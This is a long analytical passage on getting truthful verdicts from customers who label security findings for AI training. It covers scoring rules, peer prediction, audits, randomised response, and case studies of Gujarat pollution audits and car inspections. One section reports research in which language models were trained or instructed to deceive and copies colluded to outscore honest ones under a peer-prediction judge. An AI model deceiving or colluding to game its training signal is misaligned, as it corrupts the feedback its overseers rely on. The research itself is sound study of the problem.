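These methods can fail when labelers share an interest, even if nobody lies about what they want. In the work of Kleine Buening and colleagues, honesty means reporting one's real preferences, and the best model is the one that labelers would like most on average. If every partner prefers not to hear about flaws that take a month to repair, an honest partner says so, and a model that withholds those flaws is best by definition. Wojtowicz and colleagues require their rules to be *unanimous*, meaning the model must carry out any preference that all labelers share. That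 is sensible for questions of taste, but here it would require the model to stay silent about serious flaws.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes the roles that people's judgments can play in training, including evidence and authority. Partners plausibly have authority over what their product promises and which risks they accept, but their verdict on whether an attacker can read the database is only evidence about a factual question. A strategyproof rule can protect judgments about promises and acceptable risks from manipulation, but it can't turn a partner's preference that a flaw go unreported into evidence that the flaw is absent.

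### When only one partner can judge

If a finding concerns a company's private code and only the company has judged it, a median rule returns the company's verdict, because the median of a single number is that number. Kleine Buening and colleagues include the case of one labeler, in which their error bound matches existing results for ordinary training. A lone labeler has nobody to outvote and no reason to misstate its preferences, but the method gives no protection against a labeler whose preferences conflict with the truth.

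A developer could still use a median across partner companies, because the algorithm does not require labelers to judge the same outputs. The developer could use each company's own findings to estimate how that company responds to features such as the size of a repair, then take the median of these estimates. This would limit the influence of one unusually evasive company on a shared model. It would not show whether that company was right about any particular flaw, or correct for an aversion that most companies share.

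The developer would also have to know which partner gave each verdict, so it couldn't make these estimates for any feedback that Anthropic has separated from the customer who gave it.

### Lies that no training rule can discourage

These results all measure a labeler's gain by what happens in training. Kleine Buening and colleagues count the reward from the final model, Wojtowicz and colleagues count the effects of the model's decisions, and Hao and Duan count the labeler's weight. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves that two parties who guide a model's repeated retraining can't gain by misreporting, but it counts only their satisfaction with what the model eventually produces. None of these measures includes a verdict's effects outside training, such as those on a repair deadline or an auditor's file.

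A partner may care about the record but not about the model. Every training rule is trivially strategyproof for such a partner, because strategyproofness requires only that lying bring no gain through the model, and this partner gains nothing from the model whether it lies or not. Any benefit outside training, even a slightly shorter list of open tickets, is then enough to make lying the better choice.

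Most partners probably want an accurate model as well as to avoid repairs, but their interest in the model may be too weak to matter. Suppose an accurate model is worth 1,000 days of work to a partner, and a single verdict has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the model becomes accurate. An honest verdict is then worth a tenth of a day to the partner on average. A partner that can avoid a three-day repair by denying a real flaw gains thirty times as much by lying. These numbers are invented, but the chance that one verdict matters must be small in any system that trains on verdicts from many partners.

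Combining verdicts in a way that resists manipulation can make misreporting worse. Taking the median limits a liar's influence because most individual answers, honest or not, don't change the result. A partner that knows its verdict will almost certainly not affect the model has little reason to tell the truth if doing so puts it at even a small disadvantage. The developer may end up with a rule that nobody can exploit, but with verdicts that partners chose for the sake of their own records.

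To change those verdicts, the developer has to change what partners gain or lose outside the model, for example through payments or audits, which the next section covers. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) uses payments designed to make truthful reporting the best strategy. A developer could also ask for two answers, one that closes the finding in the partner's own system and a confidential one used only for training. A partner might fear that a court could obtain the confidential answer, and nothing would force that answer to be accurate. But if the partner trusted the arrangement, the confidential answer would no longer affect its deadlines or audits, and a better training rule could address its remaining reasons to lie.

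## Ways to make truthful verdicts worth giving

A developer can pay for honest verdicts if it has something to compare them with, ideally the truth. It often becomes clear eventually whether a claim about software is true, for example when a tester reproduces the attack, the partner releases a patch, or a criminal uses the flaw.

### Paying for an accurate probability

Instead of answering yes or no, the partner could state a probability r that the flaw is real, and the developer could pay once the truth comes out. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which the partner expects to earn most by stating the probability it actually believes. The quadratic rule pays

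K[1 − (x − r)²],

where K is the largest possible payment and x is 1 if the flaw turns out to be real and 0 if it doesn't. If the partner believes the flaw is real with probability p, its expected payment is

K[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

The partner controls only the last term, which costs it nothing when r equals p and more as r moves further from p. If K is $1,000 and the partner's belief is 80%, it earns an average of $840 by honestly reporting 80%, $800 by reporting 100%, and $480 by reporting 20%.

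The rule can fail when the partner also gains from the report in another way. Suppose company policy lets it close any finding it rates below 50%, which saves it $50,000. A partner that thinks the flaw is 80% likely to be real would then report just under 50%, because doing so costs it only 9% of K. Honesty would pay better only if K were above roughly $556,000. That threshold falls to $200,000 if the partner is certain the flaw is real, but rises to $5 million if it thinks the probability is 60%. The lies that are hardest to prevent are also the smallest, and in the 60% case the reported probability moves by only about ten points. These lies therefore distort training less if the developer uses the probabilities themselves than if it converts them to "real" or "not real".

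*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care about the decision that follows from their forecast. In its example, a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony asks a forecaster for the chance of rain, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision, so that the payment and the outside gain add up to a proper score. For the partner above, this would mean an extra $50,000 whenever it reports 50% or more.

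The mayor has to know what the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows this only roughly, she can't guarantee honesty, but she can limit how far the forecast strays from an honest one. Partners would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their repair costs, and those with the worst software would be paid the most.

The partner's best report also depends on which findings get resolved. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but a failed attempt proves little, so true findings are resolved more often than false ones. Suppose a partner is 80% sure that a flaw is real and expects proof to emerge for a quarter of real flaws. If the developer counts every unresolved finding as false, the partner will report 20%, because its pay depends on whether the flaw is proven, and the chance of that is 20%. If the developer pays only for resolved findings, and only true findings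 are ever resolved, the partner does best to report 100% every time.

The partner may also be able to influence the outcome. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a committee member who can veto an applicant, and so can always make a negative rating agree with the result. A partner that denies a flaw and refuses to let anyone test for it is in a similar position. The developer can avoid these problems by choosing findings at random and paying independent testers to examine them, whatever the partner answered.

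### Comparing verdicts with other verdicts

When the truth about a finding may never be known, the developer can compare a partner's verdict on it with someone else's. Miller and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2005) called their version of this idea *peer prediction*.

The paper's worked example, applied to findings, shows why simply paying reviewers to agree with each other doesn't work. In the example, half of all findings are real, and a reviewer concludes "real" for 85% of real flaws and 45% of false ones. A reviewer who concludes "not real" should still expect a 54% chance that the next reviewer will say "real", so if the developer paid for agreement, this reviewer would say "real" too.

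Peer prediction turns each verdict into a forecast of the next reviewer's verdict. For example, if a reviewer says "real", the developer calculates a 71% chance that the next reviewer will also say "real". If the reviewer says "not real", the developer calculates a 54% chance that the next one will say "real". The developer then scores the forecast against the next reviewer's answer with a proper scoring rule, such as the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that answer. An honest verdict produces the forecast that matches the reviewer's own beliefs, so honesty earns the highest score on average, as long as the next reviewer is honest too. Reviewers don't have to do the calculation, but they have to trust the developer to do it correctly.

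A partner that concludes "real" averages −0.60 points if it says so and −0.67 if it denies the flaw, so the advantage of honesty is only about 0.065 points. The developer can add a constant to make the payments positive without affecting the incentive. Miller and colleagues point out that scaling up all the payments will overcome a conflict of interest once the expected advantage of honesty exceeds the outside gain. Outweighing a gain of $50,000 would require paying about $773,000 per point. A partner that said "real" would then receive about $700,000 more if the next reviewer agreed than if the next reviewer didn't. Few companies would want that much money to depend on a stranger's opinion of one finding.

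This scheme also requires the developer to know how often reviewers confirm real and false findings. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, avoids this by asking each judge for a verdict and a prediction of how the other judges will answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) explains that a verdict earns more when it is more common than the judges predicted. If every judge predicts that 20% will say "real" and 30% do, those who said it each earn ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, while the majority each earn ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Judges in a minority can therefore give their verdicts without losing money, but Prelec's guarantee that the method rewards truthful answers holds for large groups.

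### When judges share a reason to deny

If there are few judges but many findings, the developer can score the judges on the pattern of their answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh. Under that rule, two judges gain a point if they agree about the same finding, and lose a point if one judge's answer to a second finding matches the other judge's answer to a third. The judges don't know which findings will be used for which comparison.

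In one of their examples, two honest judges both reach one conclusion (say, "real") 40% of the time and the other 30% of the time, so they agree on 70% of findings. Their answers to unrelated findings would match 50.5% of the time by chance, so honest judges earn 0.195 points on average (0.70 − 0.505). If both judges deny everything, their answers always match, both on the same finding and on different ones, so they earn nothing.

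The *correlated agreement* method of Shnayder and colleagues extends this to forms with more than two answers by rewarding any pair of answers that occurs together more often than it would by chance. A "high" from one judge and a "critical" from the other could then count as agreement. They prove that no strategy earns more than honesty in equilibrium, and that answering without looking at the finding earns strictly less. But they assume that judges care only about the payment, which excludes their own example of a person who misrates a restaurant to send it more customers. It also excludes a partner that misrates a flaw to avoid a repair.

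Partners with no outside stake can also beat the method if they can both see some feature of a finding other than whether it is real. If half of all findings are expensive to fix, two partners could deny every expensive finding and confirm every cheap one. They would always agree about the same finding, and their answers to different findings would match half the time, so each would earn 0.5 points, over twice what honesty earns, without investigating anything. If cheap and expensive findings are equally likely to be real, an honest partner paired with one of these two would earn nothing on average. Larger payments would only increase the dishonest rule's advantage.

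*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when judges can observe more than one signal about each item, no all-purpose peer-prediction method can ensure in every setting that the judges do best as a group by telling the truth.

The evidence on whether people exploit such schemes is mixed. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) cites an experiment in which people coordinated on uninformative answers to collect the payments. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study where this did not seem to be a problem, possibly because there were too many available answers to coordinate easily. Partners with similar repair costs might coordinate without communicating.

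So the choice of peer probably matters more than the formula. Comparing a partner with an outside tester would remove the shared interest, but a developer that already has a reliable tester's verdict could train on that instead. Peer prediction also requires participants to have tasks in common, and a company that judges findings only in its own private code has no tasks in common with a peer. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) applies the method to participants who train a shared model without pooling their data, and it still requires each participant to share at least one task with a peer.

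### Peer prediction with language models as the judges

Recent work uses these methods to train language models, which, unlike the customers, have no reason to avoid repairs. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have an "expert" model predict one model's answer with and without seeing another model's answer. They score the other model by how much its answer improves the prediction. They first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers, which recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied the correct answers.

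Their tests of collusion are the most relevant to partners. They used four copies of a model and instructed some to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but deceivers scored better once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest copies still tended to score higher in an evenly divided group, and results with three deceivers were mixed. Qiu and colleagues consider protection against collusion an unsolved problem.

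Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's habit of adopting whatever the user seems to believe. They had the model answer each true-or-false question many times and used these answers as the group of judges. After training, the model reversed 4% of its answers under pressure from a user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method needs no answer key, but for the same reason it can only bring out what the model already believes.

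*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards models according to how much their answers reveal about each other's. No strategy earns more than honesty under this rule, but a model that consistently swapped "true" and "false" would earn just as much, since its answers would contain the same information.

A developer could use methods like these to train AI reviewers that give a second opinion on a partner's denials. That would help the developer find suspicious verdicts but would not give the partner a reason to stop making them.

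### Audits and the size of the penalty

An audit checks some of the partner's denials and penalises the false ones. Let G be what the partner gains from a false denial, a the probability that the developer audits it, and F the penalty. The partner gains G and loses aF on average, so honesty is at least as good as lying if

aF ≥ G.

For a gain of $50,000, the necessary penalty depends on the audit rate and on how often an audit recognises a false denial:

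| Share of denials audited | Penalty if audits catch every false denial | Penalty if they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000,000 | $6,250,000 |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| 25% | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 100% | $50,000 | $62,500 |

These figures assume that the partner keeps its gain even when caught. If it also has to make the repair it tried to avoid, the penalty can fall to $950,000 at a 5% audit rate and $150,000 at 25%, provided the audits catch every lie.

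Mistaken audits hurt honest partners. If auditors wrongly reject 5% of the correct denials they audit, and the penalty is just large enough to deter lying, each correct denial costs the partner an average of $2,500, whatever the audit rate. A partner that correctly denies 100 findings a year would expect to lose $250,000, and might start confirming false findings to avoid the risk.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* proves that a simple rule that only checks answers against the truth gives stronger incentives with fewer audits than the all-purpose peer prediction methods the paper studies. This is because peer prediction has to make honesty attractive to a judge even when all the other judges have settled on an uninformative answer, while an audit only has to make it attractive to one judge at a time.

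The same paper suggests that the chance of an audit could depend on what people report. If the penalty is fixed at $200,000, a denial that saves the partner $50,000 needs a 25% chance of an audit, but one that saves $2,000 needs only 1%. The developer could therefore spend most of its audit budget on denials of expensive flaws, and it would need only a rough estimate of the repair cost to do this.

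A developer would probably struggle to collect $200,000 from a customer. The customer pays the developer, can move to a competitor, and has no obligation to provide verdicts for training. Courts in many common-law countries also refuse to enforce contractual penalties that are far out of proportion to the harm. An open-source maintainer may have no contract with the developer.

In practice, the largest penalty the developer can impose is probably withdrawing benefits such as a discount, free usage or early access to new models. If those benefits are worth $30,000 to the customer, a false denial that saves $50,000 still pays, even when the developer audits every denial. Miller and colleagues suggest collecting deposits in advance to guarantee payment in their scheme. A deposit would guarantee payment here too, but the customer would have to put down money to join a scheme that audits them.

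Bonuses are easier to offer than penalties but cost the developer far more. A partner would accept a $200,000 bonus for each honest confirmation that is audited and upheld. If the developer audits 25% of confirmations, this bonus gives the same incentive as the penalty but costs an average of $50,000 per honest confirmation. The penalty costs the developer nothing beyond the audits if everyone is honest. How reliable the audits are also depends on the auditor's independence. A field experiment in Gujarat, described in the next section, shows that this independence depends on who hires and pays the auditor.

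### Findings with known answers

A developer can use *seeded findings*, whose truth it already knows, to measure a partner's error rate. Seeded findings can also encourage honesty if the partner's rewards depend on its verdicts on them.

Companies that hire people to label training data use the same technique and call the items "golden questions". Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that such questions need clear-cut answers and must look like all the others. They propose choosing the items for which a model predicts human preferences with the most certainty. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these questions with obvious attention checks that told people which option to select. Annotators who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining work than those who missed at least one.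 This gap was wider for the golden questions than for the attention checks.

The experiment shows that realistic questions are better at identifying careful annotators. However, none of its participants stood to gain from a wrong answer, and clear-cut questions could be a poor test of people who do. A partner is unlikely to deny a flaw that any engineer would recognise at once. It could more easily deny an arguable flaw, but the selection method would leave those out.

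Liu and colleagues also analyse a contract with a basic wage and a bonus for annotators who pass the test. Annotators reduce their effort towards the lowest level likely to pass, so adding more questions improves the contract much more slowly than ordinary statistics would predict. Partners could exploit a pass mark more damagingly, because a mark of 90% would let them deny one real flaw in ten, and they could choose the flaws that are most expensive to repair. Scoring each answer by the cost of the repair would make this harder.

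A developer can test a customer's honesty with real flaws that testers have already reproduced. This is safer than planting a dangerous flaw in the customer's product, which would be unacceptable. The developer sends the report without the demonstration, records the customer's verdict, and then immediately reveals the demonstration. The customer should know in advance that the developer will sometimes withhold demonstrations. Withholding evidence makes honest mistakes more likely, so the result measures the customer's skill as well as its honesty.

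Seeding also takes more testing than auditing, because the developer has to test findings before it knows which ones the partner will deny. With 1,000 findings and 200 denials, checking 5% of findings in advance takes 50 tests, while auditing 5% of denials takes 10. The developer can also seed false findings, which would expose partners that confirm everything. But these waste engineers' time, and sending them to overloaded open-source maintainers would be hard to justify.

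### Asking questions that cost less to answer honestly

Lowering G can also satisfy the audit inequality. The simplest way to lower it is to ask "Is it real?" and "Will you fix it?" separately, so that a partner can decline to repair a flaw without denying that it exists.

Suppose that $45,000 of the $50,000 gain comes from avoiding the repair and $5,000 from keeping an admission out of the files. Asking separate questions removes the $45,000, so the penalty needed at a 25% audit rate falls from $200,000 to $20,000. A third question, on whether the flaw affects security, would preserve the distinction curl's maintainers drew between vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs.

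Asking separately whether a flaw is real and whether the partner will fix it helps only if answering "real, but we won't fix it" saves the partner work. If a contract sets a deadline for fixing every confirmed flaw, or a director has to sign off on each accepted risk, "not real" is still the easier answer, so the partner's own procedures matter as much as the developer's form.

To remove the remaining $5,000, the developer could ask for the confidential training verdict suggested earlier, kept apart from compliance records. An outside organisation could hold these verdicts, pass on only what training requires, and delete the rest. The engineer who investigated the flaw could answer without going through the manager responsible for the deadline. The verdicts could still be disclosed in court.

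There is also an ethical objection. If a customer marks a flaw "not real" in the official record and "real" in the confidential one, the developer is helping the customer keep a false record of a flaw that could harm other people. The arrangement is easier to defend when the customer officially marks the flaw "accepted risk", because it then admits the flaw to its auditors and withholds only the technical details, which it gives to the developer.

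### Randomised response

In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask people embarrassing questions without learning any individual's answer. Applied to findings, it would work as follows. An engineer privately draws one of two statements: "This flaw is real", with probability P, or "This flaw is not real", with probability 1 − P. The engineer answers "true" or "false" without revealing which statement came up. If π is the share of findings that are real, the expected share of "true" answers is

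λ = Pπ + (1 − P)(1 − π),

so the developer can estimate

π = (λ − 1 + P) / (2P − 1),

as long as P is not one half.

Suppose partners have officially denied 1,000 findings and P is 75%. If engineers answer "true" for 40% of the findings, an estimated (0.40 − 0.25)/0.50, or 30%, of the denied flaws are real. But a "true" answer to any one finding only raises the probability that the flaw is real from 30% to 56%, and the engineer can always say that the other statement came up.

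This protection makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone answered the direct question honestly, so the developer needs about 4.6 times as many answers for the same precision. The developer also can't ask about the same finding again with a fresh draw, because repeated answers would gradually reveal the truth.

The answers could still be useful for training. If engineers follow the procedure, each answer has a known 25% chance of being wrong, whatever the flaw costs to repair. The procedure therefore replaces a bias the developer can't measure with random noise it can correct using the statistical methods described earlier, which require constant, known error rates.

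But the method removes a reason to lie without giving engineers a reason to tell the truth. An engineer who wants to protect the company can follow the draw but answer as if every flaw were false. A few such engineers would be impossible to detect. If all of them did it, about 25% of answers would be "true" and the developer would wrongly conclude that none of the denied flaws were real. An engineer who ignored the draw and always said "false" would be easier to notice, because honest use of the method produces at least 25% "true" answers over many findings.

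### Patches as evidence from conduct

A partner's actions after receiving a finding can be more informative than its verdict. Repairs take effort, so a partner that calls a flaw "not real" and then changes the code in question gives the developer a reason to doubt the verdict.

A code change doesn't reliably show that a reported vulnerability was real. Engineers sometimes change harmless code because this is quicker than arguing. They may rewrite a whole module for unrelated reasons, or fix an ordinary bug that doesn't affect security, as curl's maintainers did many times. A commercial customer may also change code only to improve its score on a security dashboard.

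The absence of a patch is even weaker evidence. The partner may have a long backlog, rely on a firewall to block the attack, or plan to retire the product. It may also have fixed the flaw privately, or finished a fix that it hasn't released yet. In a hypothetical case where a finding is 60% likely to be real, and partners change the code within 90 days for 30% of real findings and 5% of false ones, a change raises the probability that the finding is real to 90%, while no change lowers it only to about 53%.

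If a developer rewarded the model when partners patched a flaw and penalised it when they didn't, it would recreate the bias it was trying to escape, because partners first patch the flaws that are cheap to fix. It would do better to have testers respond to a patch by running the same attack on the versions before and after the change. If the attack works on the old version and fails on the new one, the flaw was real, regardless of what the partner said or why it changed the code.

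This test needs access to both versions, which is easy to get for open-source software but requires permission for private code. Partners who know the developer is watching might also delay a patch, which would leave their users exposed for longer, or hide it in a larger update. The developer should therefore be cautious about penalizing partners whose patches contradict their denials. A partner that can correct its verdict without penalty when it releases the fix has less reason to hold the fix back.

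## What audits and compliance checks show about contested findings

Many governments rely on inspectors who have reasons to please the people they inspect. Factories hire their own pollution auditors, and drivers choose which garage tests their car. Researchers have measured how often such inspectors misreport. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator also let researchers change who chose, paid and checked the inspectors, to see whether the inspectors would report more honestly.

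### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its air and water emissions, and report the results to the state regulator. On paper, auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

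Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in their sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that some reports sold for as little as 10,000 rupees. An auditor could hardly have taken all the measurements at that price.

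Working with the regulator, the researchers tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
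- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew that these *back-checks* could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

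Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect them. Auditors at these plants reported 7% of particulate (soot and dust) readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have cleaned up for the visit. But that would not explain why so many readings fell just under the limit, and plants under the new rules also knew their dates.

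At plants under the old rules, the colleges found 56% of readings across all pollutants within the limits, and auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

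The researchers measured emissions again about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. But in the journal article, the fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

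The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many of them stayed above the limit. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed plants' behavior only where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

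### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubt that some would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could look for lenient ones even if a central fund paid the fee. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

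The accuracy bonus started a year after the other new rules, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Reports from the other plants showed no such rise. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

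The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker. When the colleges began to visit plants under the old rules, audit firms whose clients had just received a visit reported more accurately at other plants of that kind, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, by Pensamiento and Valdés, describes a laboratory experiment designed to separate two other parts of the package by varying whether a supplier chooses its auditor, pays it, or both.

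Gujarat's regulator approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, which funded the study. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed fee. J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme includes both changes but not back-checks or accuracy bonuses. If the regulator dropped them, the 80% improvement may not have lasted. Duflo and colleagues also warned that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors over a longer period.

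### Inspectors who compete for customers

Car inspections produce enormous records that researchers can study without running an experiment. In New York State, licensed private garages test whether a car's emissions controls work. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price, and many earn far more from repairs and servicing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

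Researchers analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 and counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles. About 93% of cars passed. After they accounted for location, year, mileage and the car's age, make and model, each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Cars in areas with many garages might be in better condition, so the researchers looked for cases where competition should matter less. Some facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, and competition had no detectable effect on those cars' pass rates either.

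The most convincing comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the fault codes in the car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car with too many unfinished self-checks fails. The rules allow two unfinished checks for cars up to model year 2000 and only one for newer cars, so the trick works better on older cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better maintenance in busy areas would not explain this difference.

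Bennett and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could not identify individual false passes. They cite earlier studies, mostly of an older tailpipe test, that estimated garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If those estimates are roughly right, most of the leniency would exist even without an extra competing garage nearby.

When Sweden ended a monopoly on car inspections in 2010, it tried to give inspectors less reason to be lenient by barring inspection companies from repairing cars and letting them compete on price. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million inspections from 2010 to 2015, when the number of stations more than doubled. An earlier version, in Habte (2018), *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, estimated that one more competitor raised the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points.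 About 29% of cars failed, so each added competitor reduced failures by 1.5% to 3%, which is at least as large as the effect in New York.

The Swedish estimates come from comparing each station before and after rivals arrived, and from using local population to predict where rivals would open. Neither method fully rules out other causes. For example, a growing town may have both new stations and newer cars, which pass more often. But the result makes it harder to blame leniency on the repair business alone.

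More recently, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, by Barahona, Montero and Skorin, found a similar pattern in Chile, where misreporting began as soon as inspection stations had competitors. Giving each local market to a single company lowered approval rates and produced lasting reductions in emissions without making the service worse. Companies could still compete for the right to serve a market, but drivers could no longer take their cars to a more lenient rival.

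Inspectors may also relax their standards when work becomes scarce. After the US government stopped requiring audits of some smaller grants, auditors who had lost clients became more lenient towards recipients of larger grants, according to *Contagious Deregulation*.

An inspector with a conflict of interest may still be useful. *Watchdogs or Accomplices?* (Choudhary and Gupta, 2025) studied a change in India's rules on which companies needed an outside audit for tax purposes, and estimated that the audits could increase tax payments by around 45% on average. An inspector who overlooks some problems may report others, and a company that expects any inspection may be more careful.

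### Checking an inspection after the fact

Back-checks can be hard to interpret. In California, officials stop cars at the roadside and retest their emissions. The state's Bureau of Automotive Repair (BAR) found that 14% of 25,148 cars that had passed their official test at the first attempt failed at the roadside within a year. Some of the original passes were probably false, but some cars must have developed faults after an honest test, and the failure rate includes both.

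In Gujarat, the colleges reduced this problem by returning within days. A developer checking a partner's verdict on software is in a better position than either, because a tester can run the attack months later on exactly the version the partner judged. The developer would have to record how the partner had configured the software, since a changed firewall setting could make a correct denial look false.

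### Disputes over security scans

Some security programmes already have formal rules for customers who dispute a scanner's finding. Two of the best known are one for card payments and one for cloud services used by the US government. This section describes their rules as of 2025, when the government programme had begun to overhaul its process.

Many companies that accept card payments must have an approved scanning vendor examine their internet-facing systems every three months. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, approves these vendors and sets their rules. A customer that considers a finding false must send the vendor written evidence, such as configuration files or a list of installed patches, explain how it obtained the evidence, and attest that the evidence is accurate. The vendor decides whether the evidence is good enough, but it can't delete a disputed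 finding from the report. Its decision applies only to that quarter's scan, so if the finding appears again, the customer must submit evidence again and the vendor must reconsider it.

These rules stop a customer from closing a finding with one click, but the customer still chooses and pays the vendor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. A vendor that accepts weak evidence might keep clients that a stricter one would lose. This is an inference from the incentives, and it doesn't show that vendors behave this way.

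Under the older process of FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, a cloud provider that disagreed with a scan result filed a "deviation request" and had to supply evidence for it. The provider could argue that the finding was false, that the risk was lower than the scan indicated, or that fixing the flaw would stop the service from working. An official at the government agency that used the service made the decision, and agencies do not depend on providers for fees.

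Providers benefited from a lower risk rating because they had 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. Approved deviations had no fixed end date, but an independent assessor was supposed to review them during the yearly assessment. The provider normally paid that assessor, so the review reintroduced part of the conflict of interest.

Both programmes distinguish a claim that the finding is false from a claim that the risk is acceptable, and require different evidence for each. Neither was designed to produce training data, but their files contain reasons that can be checked, which a list of dismissed alerts lacks.

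### Requiring proof of a denial

The software company Splunk applies a similar rule to its own AI system. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu describes a tool he built there to assess flaws that outside researchers report for a reward. The tool may label a report a false positive, a duplicate or a customer's configuration mistake only if it has positive evidence. To call a report a duplicate, for example, it must show that both reports have the same root cause and affect the same operation. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the result stays "incomplete".

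When the tool checks source code, two AI reviewers work separately, and it posts no verdict if they still disagree after comparing findings. A person can change the verdict afterwards. Nitu reports that he spent two months and hundreds of test runs correcting mismatches between the tool's verdicts and the reviewed ones, and that the earlier kinds of mismatch had stopped appearing by the end. He gives no error rate, and Splunk both owns the software and checks the evidence. The rule should reduce careless denials, but an outsider can't tell whether it also prevents self-interested ones.

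The rule could make a large difference in training. In the earlier example of a partner who dislikes expensive repairs, the model got +1 for a confirmation and −1 for a denial. Suppose instead that a denial counts as −1 only if the partner proves it, and as 0 otherwise. Suppose partners can disprove 80% of false findings about both cheap and serious flaws, but can never disprove a real flaw. The last row adds a third kind of finding, a vague warning that is usually wrong but hard to disprove. Partners confirm the real ones and can disprove only 10% of the false ones. All of these figures are invented.

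| Kind of finding | Chance of being real | Average reward if every denial counts | Average reward if only proven denials count | Average reward with correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flaw | 60% | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Serious, costly flaw | 90% | −0.10 | +0.37 | +0.80 |
| Vague warning | 20% | −0.60 | +0.12 | −0.60 |

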